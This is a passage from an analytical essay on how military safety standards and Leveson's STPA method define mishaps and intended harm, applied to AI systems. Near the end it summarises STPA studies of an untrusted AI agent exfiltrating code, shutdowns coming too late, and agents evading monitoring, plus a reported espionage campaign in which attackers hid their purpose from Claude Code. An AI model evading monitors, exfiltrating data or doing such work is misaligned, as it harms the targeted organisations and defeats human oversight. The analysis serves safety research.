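"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused harm, selected from a database of more than 800 reported incidents and controversies. It sorts the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product could do. In Michigan, an algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating and classed 97 percent of the country's English tests as suspicious, after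 which the government began canceling visas.

Raji and colleagues selected the 283 cases for failure, so the cases can't show what share of AI harm comes from failure. Some also fit the view in this section. Raji and colleagues class the English tests as a failure of design, but software with a bad design can still meet its specification. They reject the vendor's specification as the test of whether a product works, because meeting it may not be enough to solve the problem. They would count the cruise control that follows too closely as a failure, while this section counts it as correct operation, but the crash is a mishap either way.

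Their objection is stronger when applied to priorities. A safety team that starts by listing what a model can do may never ask whether the model can do the job customers bought it for. Khlaaf and colleagues partly avoided this problem, because their tests recorded Codex's failures and two of their three sample hazards involve biased or defective code.

The strongest reply in 2026 is that the premise has changed, because AI agents now regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Raji and colleagues called worries about humans losing control of very intelligent AI extremely premature, but their cases end in 2021. Codex's trouble with four variables, the kind of weakness on which the 1E rating was based, is not evidence about current agents. Khlaaf and colleagues had warned that this risk might grow as the model advanced. If the probability rose to level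 D, the decision would go to upper management under their table, and at level C operations would have to stop.

Better models don't remove the other half of the problem. Raji and colleagues give the example of software meant to detect criminality from a person's face. No model can do this, however capable, because a face doesn't contain the information. A more capable model might make the mistake worse by giving more convincing reasons for its answers.

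### Harm the user wanted

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose model how to make a strong cleaner for a stained floor. The model gives a correct recipe, and the fumes injure a neighbor with asthma. Neither the company nor the user intended the injury, so on this view it is a mishap even though the model worked correctly. If another user asks the same question in order to injure the neighbor, and the same recipe causes the same injury, it isn't a mishap, at least if the user's intention counts. ISO makes a similar distinction by excluding use "with the intention to cause harm" from its definition of misuse.

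An engineer who assesses the model in advance doesn't know which user will ask, but can still record the recipe as a hazard. A hazard only has to be a condition that could lead to a mishap, and the recipe could lead to one in the hands of the careless user. Some measures, such as declining to give the recipe, would stop both users.

But a measure that protects against careless use may not prevent malicious use. For example, the standard would allow a warning to open the windows as part of the solution. The warning would protect the neighbor from an accident, but a poisoner would also learn from it to keep the windows shut.

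When a hostile group asks for help with a weapon, it intends nearly all of the harm that follows. An engineer who applied this view consistently could rate the chance that the weapon goes off by accident in the group's own workshop. The deaths of the intended victims would not count as mishaps, although they are the main reason Khlaaf and colleagues put weapons in their catastrophic category.

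## The view that unacceptable loss matters and intention does not

On a third view of the boundary, deaths that a hostile group causes with a model's help count even if the group intended them. Under this view, engineers should start from the outcomes people find unacceptable and work back to every way a system could contribute to them, whether or not anyone meant the harm. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, has developed this view as a general approach to safety, not as a reading of MIL-STD-882E.

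### Does "unplanned" survive?

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines an accident as an "undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss." The loss can be a death, an injury, damage to property, pollution or a failed mission, as long as the stakeholders (the people with an interest in the system) consider it unacceptable.

Leveson's definition keeps "unplanned" but joins it to "undesired" with "or," so an event that somebody planned can still be an accident if it was undesired and caused a loss. A poisoning is an accident under this definition, at least if the poisoner's desires don't count.

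Leveson has sometimes used "and" instead of "or." Ladkin quotes a 1995 book in which Leveson called an accident "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)." Leveson also uses "and" in the slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, which treat "accident," "mishap" and "loss" as synonyms and include intentional losses. An attacker plans an attack, so the slides are consistent only if "unplanned" means unplanned by the people responsible for the system. Leveson doesn't state this explicitly in the slides.

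Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a practical guide to Leveson's method, avoid the problem by writing only of "losses" instead of "accidents" or "mishaps". For clarity, they also advise engineers to leave words such as "unintended" and "accidental" out of hazard descriptions, since nobody can tell from such words which condition to prevent.

Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Her definition omits the unplanned event that MIL-STD-882E places between the hazard and the harm. She also excludes states that a system must be in to do its job. For example, a plane in flight could crash, but flight is not a hazard because an air transportation system requires it. The hazard is two planes flying closer together than the minimum separation.

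Leveson (2020) holds that people can define terms however they like, and that what matters is which definition best helps them achieve safety. The choice is therefore practical and depends on what engineers can do with the definition.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail, and combine the results. Leveson argues that this suited simpler electromechanical machines, but that in systems full of software, parts can together cause an accident even when each meets its own requirements.

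In one of the handbook's examples, Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and a pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software worked as designed and fired a live missile instead.

In another example, a rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an antitheft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

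If the live missile had hurt anybody, that would have been a mishap under MIL-STD-882E too, because nobody planned to fire it or intended the harm. A stalled ferry service isn't on the standard's list of harms, though it is a loss to people who rely on the ferries. These examples are a good argument against tying safety to malfunction, but they don't show that intention is irrelevant, because nobody in them wanted the outcome.

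Leveson instead treats safety as a matter of control. Every system needs limits on its behavior, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when the controls don't enforce those limits. The controls can be interlocks, software, procedures, regulation, insurance or a company's culture. This account doesn't depend on why a limit was crossed, so the method can be extended to deliberate harm.

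### A correct answer, taken through the method

The method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In an unofficial example, a company offers a general-purpose model to the public, and a user asks which common medicines are dangerous together. The model answers correctly. Most people ask this to avoid the combination, but this user wants to poison a relative and then does so.

STPA begins with the losses. One is loss of life or injury to people, the first entry on Leveson and Thomas's sample list. Another might be that the public loses a useful source of medical information.

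The analyst then derives the hazards, each of which must be something the designers can influence. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can't control the wind or move the nearest city but can control the release of radioactive material. The company can't control what its users are planning, but it can control what its service tells them. Two hazards follow:

- The service gives useful help to somebody who is planning a poisoning.
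- The service leaves a patient or caregiver without a warning they need.

"The model discusses medicines" is not a hazard, because the service has to discuss medicines to do its job, just as a plane has to fly. Each constraint is the reverse of a hazard, so the service must not help someone who is planning a poisoning, and it must give patients the warnings they need.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs what. The company's safety team is at the top, where it sets rules for the model and can suspend accounts. The model is below it and determines how much of an answer to release. The information released is at the bottom. Feedback travels upward through users' messages to the model and logs to the safety team. The user does not belong underneath the model, because Leveson and Thomas reserve "control" for something closer to authority, and a model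 that gives advice has no authority over the person who reads it.

The analyst then takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas say that there are exactly four ways:

| How the action is unsafe | Example for the action "give a full answer" |
|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The model withholds the answer from a caregiver who is about to combine the medicines |
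| Provided when it should not be | The model gives the answer when the user is planning to poison somebody |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The model gives the answer before a safeguard has checked the conversation |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The model goes on answering questions after the user has revealed the plan |

The second row describes the poisoning and doesn't require a malfunction. The answer can be accurate and clear, and the model can have followed every rule the company gave it. The handbook's example is an automatic brake on an airliner. Braking is appropriate after landing but dangerous during takeoff, however well the brakes work. Every unsafe control action needs a context like this, because engineers would leave out an action that was always unsafe.

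In the poisoning case, though, the context is the user's plan, so intention is still one of the facts that make the answer unsafe to give. It does not determine whether the relative's death counts, since a death from a caregiver's mistake would be the same loss.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action could happen. The user might claim to be a nurse, which the model cannot check. The company's rules might permit anything printed in a patient leaflet, in which case the model applied the rules properly and the rules are at fault. Or the user might have revealed the plan in an earlier conversation that nothing links to the current one. Analysts also look for correct control actions that have no effect, as when the safety team suspends an account and the user opens another.

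A team can derive a new requirement from each scenario, but most measures that stop more poisoners will also turn away more caregivers, which is the error in the first row of the table. Listing both errors in one table is useful because a team that looked only for misuse might miss the harm done by refusing. STPA doesn't provide a way to decide how many caregivers the model should turn away to stop one poisoner. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the losses, but that doesn't help when both errors can end in a death. The company would need to know how often each error happens, and STPA is a worst-case method that doesn't estimate frequencies.

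### Adding an attacker

Young and Leveson (2013) proposed in *Systems thinking for safety and security* that security analysts pay less attention to the threat and more to the structure that let the system become vulnerable to it.

The resulting extension, STPA-Sec, keeps the same losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions, and adds the attacker only to the loss scenarios. On the airliner, the brake controller might not brake after landing because a filter delays the signal from the wheels, or because an attacker has delayed the same signal by flooding the system with traffic. In both cases the plane doesn't slow down, and the constraint is still that the controller must brake after landing.

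The case for working this way is that investigators may never find out what somebody intended, but designers can improve the system without knowing. That is persuasive for the brakes, where the accident and the attack involve the same fault. It is less persuasive for remedies, because an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another, whereas a slow filter stays fixed. STPA-Sec therefore postpones the question of intention until the engineers look for causes, when they may need to answer it.

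### Studies of AI companies

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the danger is that it will send confidential code outside the company. The scenario comes from an earlier outline of a safety case.

Mylius traced one of 18 hazards to its causes. Some were ordinary defects, such as a bug in the function that resets the agent's memory. Others were organizational. In one scenario, the responsible team detects an attempt to take code out but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish important research and the security staff lack the authority to insist. Mylius uses this scenario to show that safety can break down even when processes run as designed.

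The glossary leaves "accident" undefined so that the analysis can cover deliberate misuse. A few lines later, though, it still includes "unplanned" when it defines an incident as an "undesired, unacceptable, and unplanned event that results in a loss."

Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The study does not show that STPA is better than other methods, because the earlier outline was never meant to be complete and, as Mylius accepts, another systematic method might have found the same causes. As evidence of the effort required, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. The engineers found these defects in hindsight, which is easier than finding them in advance.

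In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA to study how an AI developer could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop a coding agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The developer was imaginary but typical, and they reconstructed it from public documents. They identified eight hazards, including safeguards that don't match what the model can do. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team shuts the agent down too late because the decision procedure is slow or the warning arrives late, which can happen without any component breaking.

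Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With the first, a search for gaps in a planned system of control, they found that the companies' published safety frameworks name somebody who can expand a model's deployment but nobody with the matching authority to reduce it. They used the second, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to examine whether ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a loss of control even if every safeguard works as designed. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may check only that the two agree, or the company may upgrade the model overnight and leave the monitors calibrated to the old one.

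FRAM assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to get around the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent adapting its behavior to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. An analyst choosing between these methods therefore has to consider something like intention.

Carlucci and colleagues reached these findings without operational data and did not confirm that the problems occur in practice. They expect that other analysts would draw the system differently and find different hazards. They also used a language model to draft the candidate loss scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools of this kind, treating the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as parts of one control structure.

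Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a public model that correctly answers a dangerous question. The poisoning example applies their method to a different problem.

### Who chooses the losses

The obvious objection is that this view seems to count every successful shot as an accident. In outcome (a), the howitzer's shell kills its target, and "loss of life or injury to people" has no exception for enemies.

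Leveson would reply that the stakeholders choose the losses, and an army won't choose the death of someone it targets. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to write down any losses they deliberately exclude, so the choice is at least on record. A shell on its way to the target also falls outside the definition of a hazard, even if somebody lists the death as a loss, because a howitzer has to put shells on targets to do its job. The sample list of losses includes the loss of a defense mission, so the army could count a miss as the loss.

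These replies work, but like the narrow exclusion of intended effects, they rely on the system's purpose. For the howitzer, the results can match those of the view that unintended harm from correct operation is a mishap, if the stakeholders list the same harms. The two views differ over misuse. The relative's death is not a mishap, because the poisoner intends it, but it can still be a loss, because helping with it is not part of the service's purpose.

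Whether a loss counts then depends on who the stakeholders are. According to Leveson, the customer usually defines what an accident is and the government occasionally does, though insurers, user groups and professional societies can too. If a company is free to build what it wants, liability and the cost of accidents will influence its definition. Leveson and Thomas use a broader definition that includes any loss unacceptable to any stakeholder. However, their examples of stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators, and a poisoned relative may be none of these.

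The AI studies show how much this matters. All six losses on Mylius's list belong to the AI company:

- intellectual property,
- research productivity,
- reputation,
- money,
- legal compliance, and
- the capacity to operate.

If somebody used the company's model to kill a person, the death would appear on this list only as a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity. Mylius was studying the theft of code and says that a full analysis might add other people's losses, such as damage to national security, so this isn't quite a criticism of that work. But a company could copy the list without adding those losses.

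Carlucci and colleagues also define losses from the developer's point of view. They concede that this "appears to understate the stakes," but argue that mixing the company's losses with society's would blur the system's boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to act on. They count deaths as losses for society, which they treat as a higher-level stakeholder. This is reasonable as long as somebody carries out the higher-level analysis. Leveson thinks somebody should, and for a chemical plant it would include zoning, evacuation and medical care as well as the plant's valves.

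People who have no say in which losses count as accidents can still be protected if those who do have a say think of them. Leveson describes a design for a spacecraft to explore an icy moon. Its list of accidents included killing or mutating any organisms that might live there. The team listed this accident because they cared about the organisms, and another team could have left it out.

MIL-STD-882E is less flexible than STPA, which is an advantage in this respect. A contractor bound by the standard can't decide that unintentional deaths don't matter. A team using STPA whose only stakeholders were the army and the manufacturer could leave out the civilians in (d), or even the crew's hearing in (b), and still follow the steps correctly.

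A program can use both MIL-STD-882E and STPA. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) cites defense contracts that require STPA as one example of the method's use. On such a program, engineers could take the harms in MIL-STD-882E as the minimum list of losses and let stakeholders add to it. Deaths that a user of the system intends would then count as losses only if a stakeholder had added them.

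## What the wording of each revision shows, from 1969 to 2023

In 1977, the Department of Defense defined a mishap as an "unplanned event" that causes harm, and the 2000 edition kept that phrase. In 2012, MIL-STD-882E moved "unplanned" from the definition of a mishap to the definition of a hazard, and required the harm in a mishap to be "unintentional" instead.

The view that nothing a weapon does while working properly is a mishap depends on "unplanned," and the view that unintended harm from correct operation is a mishap depends on "unintentional." Leveson's view depends less on the wording because it isn't a reading of the standard.

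### Fuel in the wrong place

The original standard, the Department of Defense's *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969), had only 18 pages of main text. Its scope already included "weapons and munitions," according to a catalogue entry, NPFC's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1969). The department therefore knew when it wrote the later definitions that they would apply to things built to kill. Smith said in a 2008 briefing on the standard's history that the 1969 edition made a safety program mandatory for everything the department bought, and that the 1977 edition centered on accepting risk.

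The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), or 882A, defines a hazard as a condition "that can result in a mishap." In its example, fuel in an "undesired location" is a hazard, but "the fuel itself is not."

Fuel can burn both in its tank and on the floor, but the designers want it in the tank. By the same reasoning, the explosive in a howitzer shell is a hazard when it has leaked from a cracked shell but not while it is inside. A shell bursting over its target is also where the army wants it, so the fuel example may be the best support in any edition for leaving out (a). It doesn't support leaving out (b), because the noise that reaches the crew's ears is in an undesired location even when the gun works perfectly.

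The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), edition 882C, no longer includes the example. It defines a hazard as a condition "prerequisite to a mishap," and a condition can be an energy source or an activity. Fuel is an energy source, and there can't be a fuel fire without it, so fuel in its tank now seems to be a hazard. Firing a gun is an activity and meets the definition in the same way. The definition of a mishap had changed much less. It now included damage to the environment and ended with the synonym "Accident."

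The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), edition 882D, defines a hazard as any condition that can cause "injury, illness, or death to personnel," or damage to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention mishaps. Gun noise fits it easily. Injury to an enemy soldier fits only if the soldier counts as "personnel," and the foreword's phrase about protecting "private and public personnel" doesn't seem to include the enemy.

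The 2000 edition still defined a mishap as an unplanned event, and it required engineers to assess the "mishap risk" of each hazard. An engineer who read it literally could list gun noise as a hazard and then find no mishap to rate, because the crew planned every shot. The foreword also sets a goal of "zero mishaps," which suggests that a successful shot was not meant to count as a mishap, since an army that fired its guns could not otherwise meet the goal.

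Engineers probably didn't read the definitions so literally. The 1977 edition already listed "occupational illness" among the possible results of a mishap, and 882C included a health hazard assessment, although both editions required a mishap to be unplanned. If engineers were already counting some harm from normal operation, the 2012 wording described their practice more than it changed it.

The earlier definitions were also less binding on contractors. Under the 2000 edition, if a contract cited the standard without naming particular paragraphs, only section 4 applied, not the definitions in section 3.

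The early editions also relied less on the word "mishap." Under the 1977 edition, engineers estimated how likely a hazard was to occur, such as fuel ending up in the wrong place. Its stated purpose was to identify hazards and eliminate or control them. By 1984 the purpose included preventing mishaps, according to an abstract of *Systems safety including DOD standards*. Rodriguez points out that the 2000 edition did not define severity or probability, both of which the 2012 edition ties to a mishap.

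| Edition | A hazard is | A mishap is |
|---|---|---|
| 882A, 1977 | A condition that can result in a mishap | An unplanned event that results in harm to people or property |
| 882C, 1993 | A condition that is prerequisite to a mishap | The same, with harm to the environment added |
| 882D, 2000 | A condition that can cause harm | The same as in 1993, without the synonym "Accident" |
| 882E, 2012 | A condition that could lead to an unplanned event resulting in harm | An event that results in unintentional harm, or environmental harm from a planned event |

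### How "unintentional" got in

The department began revising the 2000 edition in 2003 and went through several drafts. Forbes (2010), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis, Task 210, Draft Revision to MIL-STD-882D*, gave the draft definition of a mishap as of October 2010. It still began with an "unplanned event or series of events" and did not include the word "unintentional," but a new sentence added environmental harm from "planned and unplanned events and accidents."

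Walker (2012) reported in a briefing, *MIL-STD-882E: Overview of Development and Objectives of Rewrite*, that the department's head of systems engineering sent the drafters new guidance in January 2011. Only system safety professionals had used the standard since 1969, and the official wanted it to suit fire protection engineers, occupational health professionals and environmental engineers as well. The term "hazard" had to "remain generic," with no separate definitions for fire or environmental hazards.

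The drafters then went through the text paragraph by paragraph. Each military service had one vote, and every change needed unanimous agreement. When the department posted the result for review, it received 522 comments, some about conflicts in definitions and terminology. The drafters settled these, also by unanimous agreement, and the department published the standard on May 11, 2012.

"Unintentional" therefore entered the definition in the eighteen months or so after Forbes's briefing, most likely during the 2011 review. Neither Walker nor Rodriguez explains why. Rodriguez lists the definition of a mishap among the key differences from the previous edition, but gives a reason only for the sentence about environmental harm.

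The January guidance is a possible explanation, though this is a guess. Occupational health professionals deal largely with routine exposure, and "unintentional injury" describes a gunner's hearing loss much better than "unplanned event" does.

The edits are better evidence. The drafters took "unplanned" out of the definition of a mishap, which they could have left alone if they had wanted every mishap to be an unplanned event. Rodriguez explained the word's addition to the definition of a hazard only as a way to emphasize what mishaps are typically like. But the hazard definition still equates an unplanned event with a mishap, and drafters who needed everyone's agreement may have kept the phrase because one service insisted on it.

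On balance, the history favors counting unintended harm from correct operation as a mishap, at least over the reading that planned events never produce one. It has little bearing on (a), because none of the reasons that Rodriguez and Walker report concerns a weapon's effect on its target. Rodriguez's slides do, however, list weapons, explosives, ordnance and combat systems among the subjects of system safety. Either the drafters thought the exclusion of intended effects too obvious to mention, or the question never came up.

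### Cadmium in the wash water

The drafting history also changes the argument from the environmental exception. The argument is that the drafters wouldn't have needed a special sentence about planned events if such events already counted.

Forbes's example of an environmental hazard shows what the sentence was for. The T-56, a turboprop aircraft engine, had compressor blades plated with nickel and cadmium. When crews washed the engine, cadmium got into the water. The washing was planned, and the water could become toxic without anything going wrong.

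The initial rating was 2B, a High risk. Capturing and treating all the wash water reduced it to 3C, a Medium risk. The program manager accepted that risk but asked for a permanent solution at the next upgrade. New aluminum blades then eliminated the hazard.

In this example, the consequences Forbes lists include possible damage to people's health from contaminated drinking water, so the sentence about environmental impacts can cover some human harm from planned events, at least indirectly.

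The argument from the exception was correct for the October 2010 draft, which defined a mishap as an unplanned event and so needed an extra sentence to cover the wash water. The drafters later changed the definition. The extra sentence may simply be left over from that draft, since the standard mostly doesn't need it.

The drafters shortened the sentence after October 2010, so they hadn't forgotten about it. They cut the reference to unplanned events and accidents, which the definition already covered, but kept "planned events," presumably because they thought those words still added something.

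Those words could add something even if planned events count as mishaps in general. The people who wash the engine don't want cadmium in the water, but they know it will be there, and somebody could argue that a harm everyone expects isn't "unintentional." The sentence rules out that argument for environmental harm, but the standard has no matching sentence for the hearing loss an army expects or the civilian deaths a commander foresees.

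So the exception is poor evidence that planned events fall outside the definition. It is somewhat better evidence that the drafters were unsure whether "unintentional" covers foreseen harm. This doubt affects both (b) and (d), and the usual argument leaves it out.

Rodriguez also records that the drafters stopped limiting the environmental severity categories to damage "that violates law or regulation." An engineer can therefore assign a severity to pollution that is planned, expected and legal.

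### The civilian harm amendment

In August 2022 the Secretary of Defense approved a plan to reduce the harm that military operations do to civilians, and called protecting them "a strategic priority as well as a moral imperative." As Hales reported, the plan had twelve objectives, including better safeguards against misidentifying targets and department-wide procedures for investigating civilian harm.

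One item, Action 4.k, required the department to update MIL-STD-882E by the end of September 2023. Safety reviews of future weapons were to include features that help protect civilians, "such as render safe, pre-planned post-launch abort, and scalable yield." A render-safe feature lets troops make a munition harmless, for instance after it fails to explode. A post-launch abort lets operators call off a missile in flight, and scalable yield lets them choose a smaller explosion.

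Aborting a strike or reducing the explosion is useful even when a weapon works perfectly. Suppose civilians walk up to the target after a crew has launched a missile. They are in danger because the missile will hit the target and explode as intended, without any malfunction. Action 4.k therefore brought harm from correct operation into safety reviews.

The resulting amendment, Change 1, is more modest than the action that prompted it. Hales describes additions in three places.

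The first defines civilian harm as the death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects that aren't military objectives, "resulting from military operations during the conduct of hostilities." People working to reduce civilian harm also consider wider effects, such as those on essential services, as far as practicable. The definition doesn't use the words "unplanned," "unintentional" or "accidental."

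The revision also changed the foreword. Between the commitment to protect people from accidents and the commitment to protect property from them, it inserted one to "mitigating risk of civilian harm," without the word "accidental." It added planners who work on civilian harm to the standard's intended users.

The addition with the most practical effect is in the mandatory text on documenting a program's approach to safety. Engineers must identify the requirements that apply to their system, and the examples now include civilian harm requirements alongside pollution rules and noise standards. They must then put each requirement into the system's specifications and pass it on to subcontractors and suppliers. But the amended passages Hales quotes don't mention render-safe features, aborts or scalable yield, so a contractor would have to learn from another document that a weapon needs them.

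Other changes were minor, such as updated references and clearer contractual language. Hales lists no change to the definitions of hazard and mishap.

The timetable may help explain this. The drafters finished their first version in June 2023 and received comments in July. The department issued the amendment on September 27, three days before the deadline. The 2012 edition had taken nine years, so the drafters probably didn't want to reopen its definitions with so little time.

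### The civilians in (d), before and after

In (d), the classification of civilian deaths near the target depends on what the commander knew and wanted. These classifications are unofficial, and the last row goes beyond (d) for comparison.

| Case | Mishap under the 1977, 1993 and 2000 wording? | Mishap under the 2012 wording? | Civilian harm since 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew civilians were there | Only if their deaths count as an event separate from the planned shot | Yes | Yes |
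| The commander expected some civilian deaths but didn't want them | Probably not, since the plan allowed for them | Yes, unless expected deaths count as intentional | Yes |
| The commander meant to kill civilians | No | No | Yes |

Under the older wording, whether the deaths of the family next door count as a mishap depends on how one describes the event. The crew planned to fire a shell at that spot, but nobody planned to kill the family, so one could call their deaths an unplanned event. The 2012 wording largely avoids this problem because "unintentional" applies to the harm. The problem remains for anyone who relies on the standard's definition of a hazard, which still refers to an "unplanned event".

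Since 2023, all three cases have counted as civilian harm, including the deliberate attack. For this one kind of loss, the department has come close to following Leveson's recommendation to name the unacceptable outcome and leave intention out of the definition. The target's death in (a) still doesn't count, because an enemy soldier isn't a civilian.

Civilian harm and mishaps overlap, but some mishaps that hurt civilians are not civilian harm. If fragments from the shell that burst early over the highway at Camp Pendleton had killed a driver, the death would have been a mishap but not civilian harm, because the Marines were giving a demonstration and not conducting hostilities.

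The new term, "civilian harm", also has no risk rating, so deaths that are civilian harm but not a mishap get no risk assessment code, and the standard's process doesn't require anyone to sign off on the risk. Engineers can still address such deaths through requirements, which apply whether or not the harm is a mishap.

Suppose the department requires that a new guided shell can be diverted as late as five seconds before impact (the figure is invented). The contractor then has to build in that ability, which could save civilians in either of the first two cases but not when the commander wants to kill them.

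Such a requirement also changes what counts as a malfunction. Without it, a shell that nobody can divert has worked correctly even when it kills civilians who have just arrived. If the requirement is in place and a shell fails to respond to the command to divert, the shell has malfunctioned, and almost anyone reading the definition would count the deaths as a mishap. An agency can therefore turn some harm from correct operation into harm from malfunction by writing a better specification, without changing the definition of a mishap.

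The amended foreword refers to the "risk" of civilian harm, and in this standard only a mishap has a risk. If the foreword uses the word as the standard defines it, at least some civilian harm must be a mishap. Two other facts could suggest that (d) wasn't a mishap before 2023. The department introduced a new term, which it might not have needed if "mishap" already covered (d), and the plan called for separate investigation procedures even though the department already had procedures for investigating mishaps.

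Neither inference is strong. Forewords aren't binding, and their wording is often loose. The department also had a simpler reason to add the term, since a policy plan required it. But the amendment shows that the department is willing to include harm from a correctly working weapon in its safety standard, so it is no longer plausible that the standard covers only malfunctions and accidents.

### Revision F and the possible replacements

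In October 2023, Hales listed a first draft of 882F among the steps to follow the review that found 62 gaps, but the working group was still undecided a year later. GlobalSpec still listed Change 1 as active and most current in June 2026, which suggests that the department had not issued a revision F by then.

Federal agencies have to use standards from outside government when that is lawful and practical, so the department asked the group to consider adopting one and canceling MIL-STD-882E. The group identified 31 candidates and drew up ten essential criteria. Only one candidate, GEIA-STD-0010 from SAE International, looked viable. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and didn't require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it. The department then told the group to ask standards bodies what else they could offer.

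The ten criteria cover matters such as risk acceptance, hazard tracking and the order of preference for reducing risk. None concerns the definition of a mishap or the treatment of intended harm. A replacement or a revision F could meet every criterion and still distinguish mishaps from intended harm differently.

The civilian harm requirements could also lose their effect without any change to the standard, because engineers can only document requirements that a policy, law or contract has created. In October 2023 a department-wide instruction on civilian harm was still waiting for the Secretary's approval. If a later Secretary withdrew the policy, the definition of civilian harm would remain in MIL-STD-882E, but engineers might find few requirements to put into a weapon's specifications.

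## Whose intention decides when an AI output causes harm

MIL-STD-882E requires the harm in a mishap to be "unintentional" but does not specify whose intention counts. When somebody uses a model's correct answer to poison a relative, the poisoner intends the death but the company that built the model does not. Whether the death is a mishap therefore depends on whose intention the reader considers.

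### Why a gun seldom raises the question

An army buys a howitzer to destroy targets, a commander chooses the target, and a crew fires. In (a), all of them wanted the target destroyed. None of them wanted the crew deafened in (b) or the barrel to burst in (c), and ordinarily none of them wanted the civilians in (d) to die. The answer is nearly always the same whether the intention that counts is the buyer's, the commander's or the crew's, so the drafters may never have noticed that the definition depends on whose intention it is.

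Counting the intentions of people outside that chain would give different answers. If the intention of the person harmed counted, every successful shot would be a mishap, since the enemy soldier in (a) didn't intend to die. If anybody's intention could rule out a mishap, a shell that burst in the barrel because a saboteur had tampered with it would not be a mishap, since the saboteur intended it to burst.

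### Unintended engagement

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on weapons that can select their own targets, specifies whose intention counts. The directive, which requires system safety in accordance with MIL-STD-882E, defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of American military operations. It doesn't apply to unguided munitions, such as ordinary howitzer shells.

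The definition of an unintended engagement doesn't require a malfunction. Suppose a drone attacks a bus because its software, working as trained, classifies long vehicles as trucks. The attack is an unintended engagement because no commander or operator chose the bus.

An enemy's intention doesn't count either. The department lists decoys, spoofing and cyberattacks among the causes of failure in these weapons, and it wants failures minimized because they can lead to unintended engagements. If an enemy lures a missile onto a hospital, the engagement is unintended even though the enemy wanted it, because the intentions that matter are those of the commander and the operator.

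The directive is also more explicit than MIL-STD-882E about how far to reduce risk. It says that minimizing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets," a statement the standard does not contain.

The definition covers harm to civilians only when it reaches "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If the commander in (d) lawfully expected and accepted some civilian deaths, those deaths are not an unintended engagement, though they may well be a mishap under the 2012 wording. The directive therefore treats such foreseen harm as intended, which favors the commander, while the standard leaves open whether foreseen harm counts as intended.

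Naming the person whose intention counts can still leave difficulties. An operator might fire at civilians against orders, intending to hit a target that the commander did not. The phrase about American military operations probably settles this case, since people an operator attacks against orders aren't targets of those operations. The directive's glossary also has an entry for weapon system safety rules, which are meant to prevent "unintended death or injury," but the department again doesn't specify whose intention counts. The entry repeats "unintended" before property damage and environmental damage, which supports applying "unintentional" to the whole list of harms in MIL-STD-882E.

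### Developer, deployer, user and the person harmed

At least four people or organizations can be involved when a general-purpose model causes harm. The developer trains the model. The deployer, often a different company, builds it into a product such as a pharmacy's chatbot. The user asks for something, and the person harmed may be the user or someone who has never heard of the model. None of them commands the others, and they may want different things.

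When an army buys a model for one job, the intended effect can be easier to identify, as it is with a howitzer. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, require an AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses," and the department tests it within those uses. A company that offers a model to the public for almost any purpose has no comparable list of uses.

The model itself is a fifth possible reference person, but it would be a bad choice even if models can intend things, which people dispute. If an agent set out on its own initiative to hurt people, the harm would be intended and so would not count as a mishap. An engineer would then have to leave an especially alarming kind of AI accident out of the hazard tracking system.

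None of the cases below involves a system that is known to be under MIL-STD-882E, so the classifications are unofficial.

### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group chose roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

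The users got what they wanted, but the result was not what Anthropic, both the developer and the deployer, wanted. Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid such work, and the group hid its purpose from the model. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organizations as appropriate and worked with the authorities. Anthropic treats the campaign as misuse in its full report.

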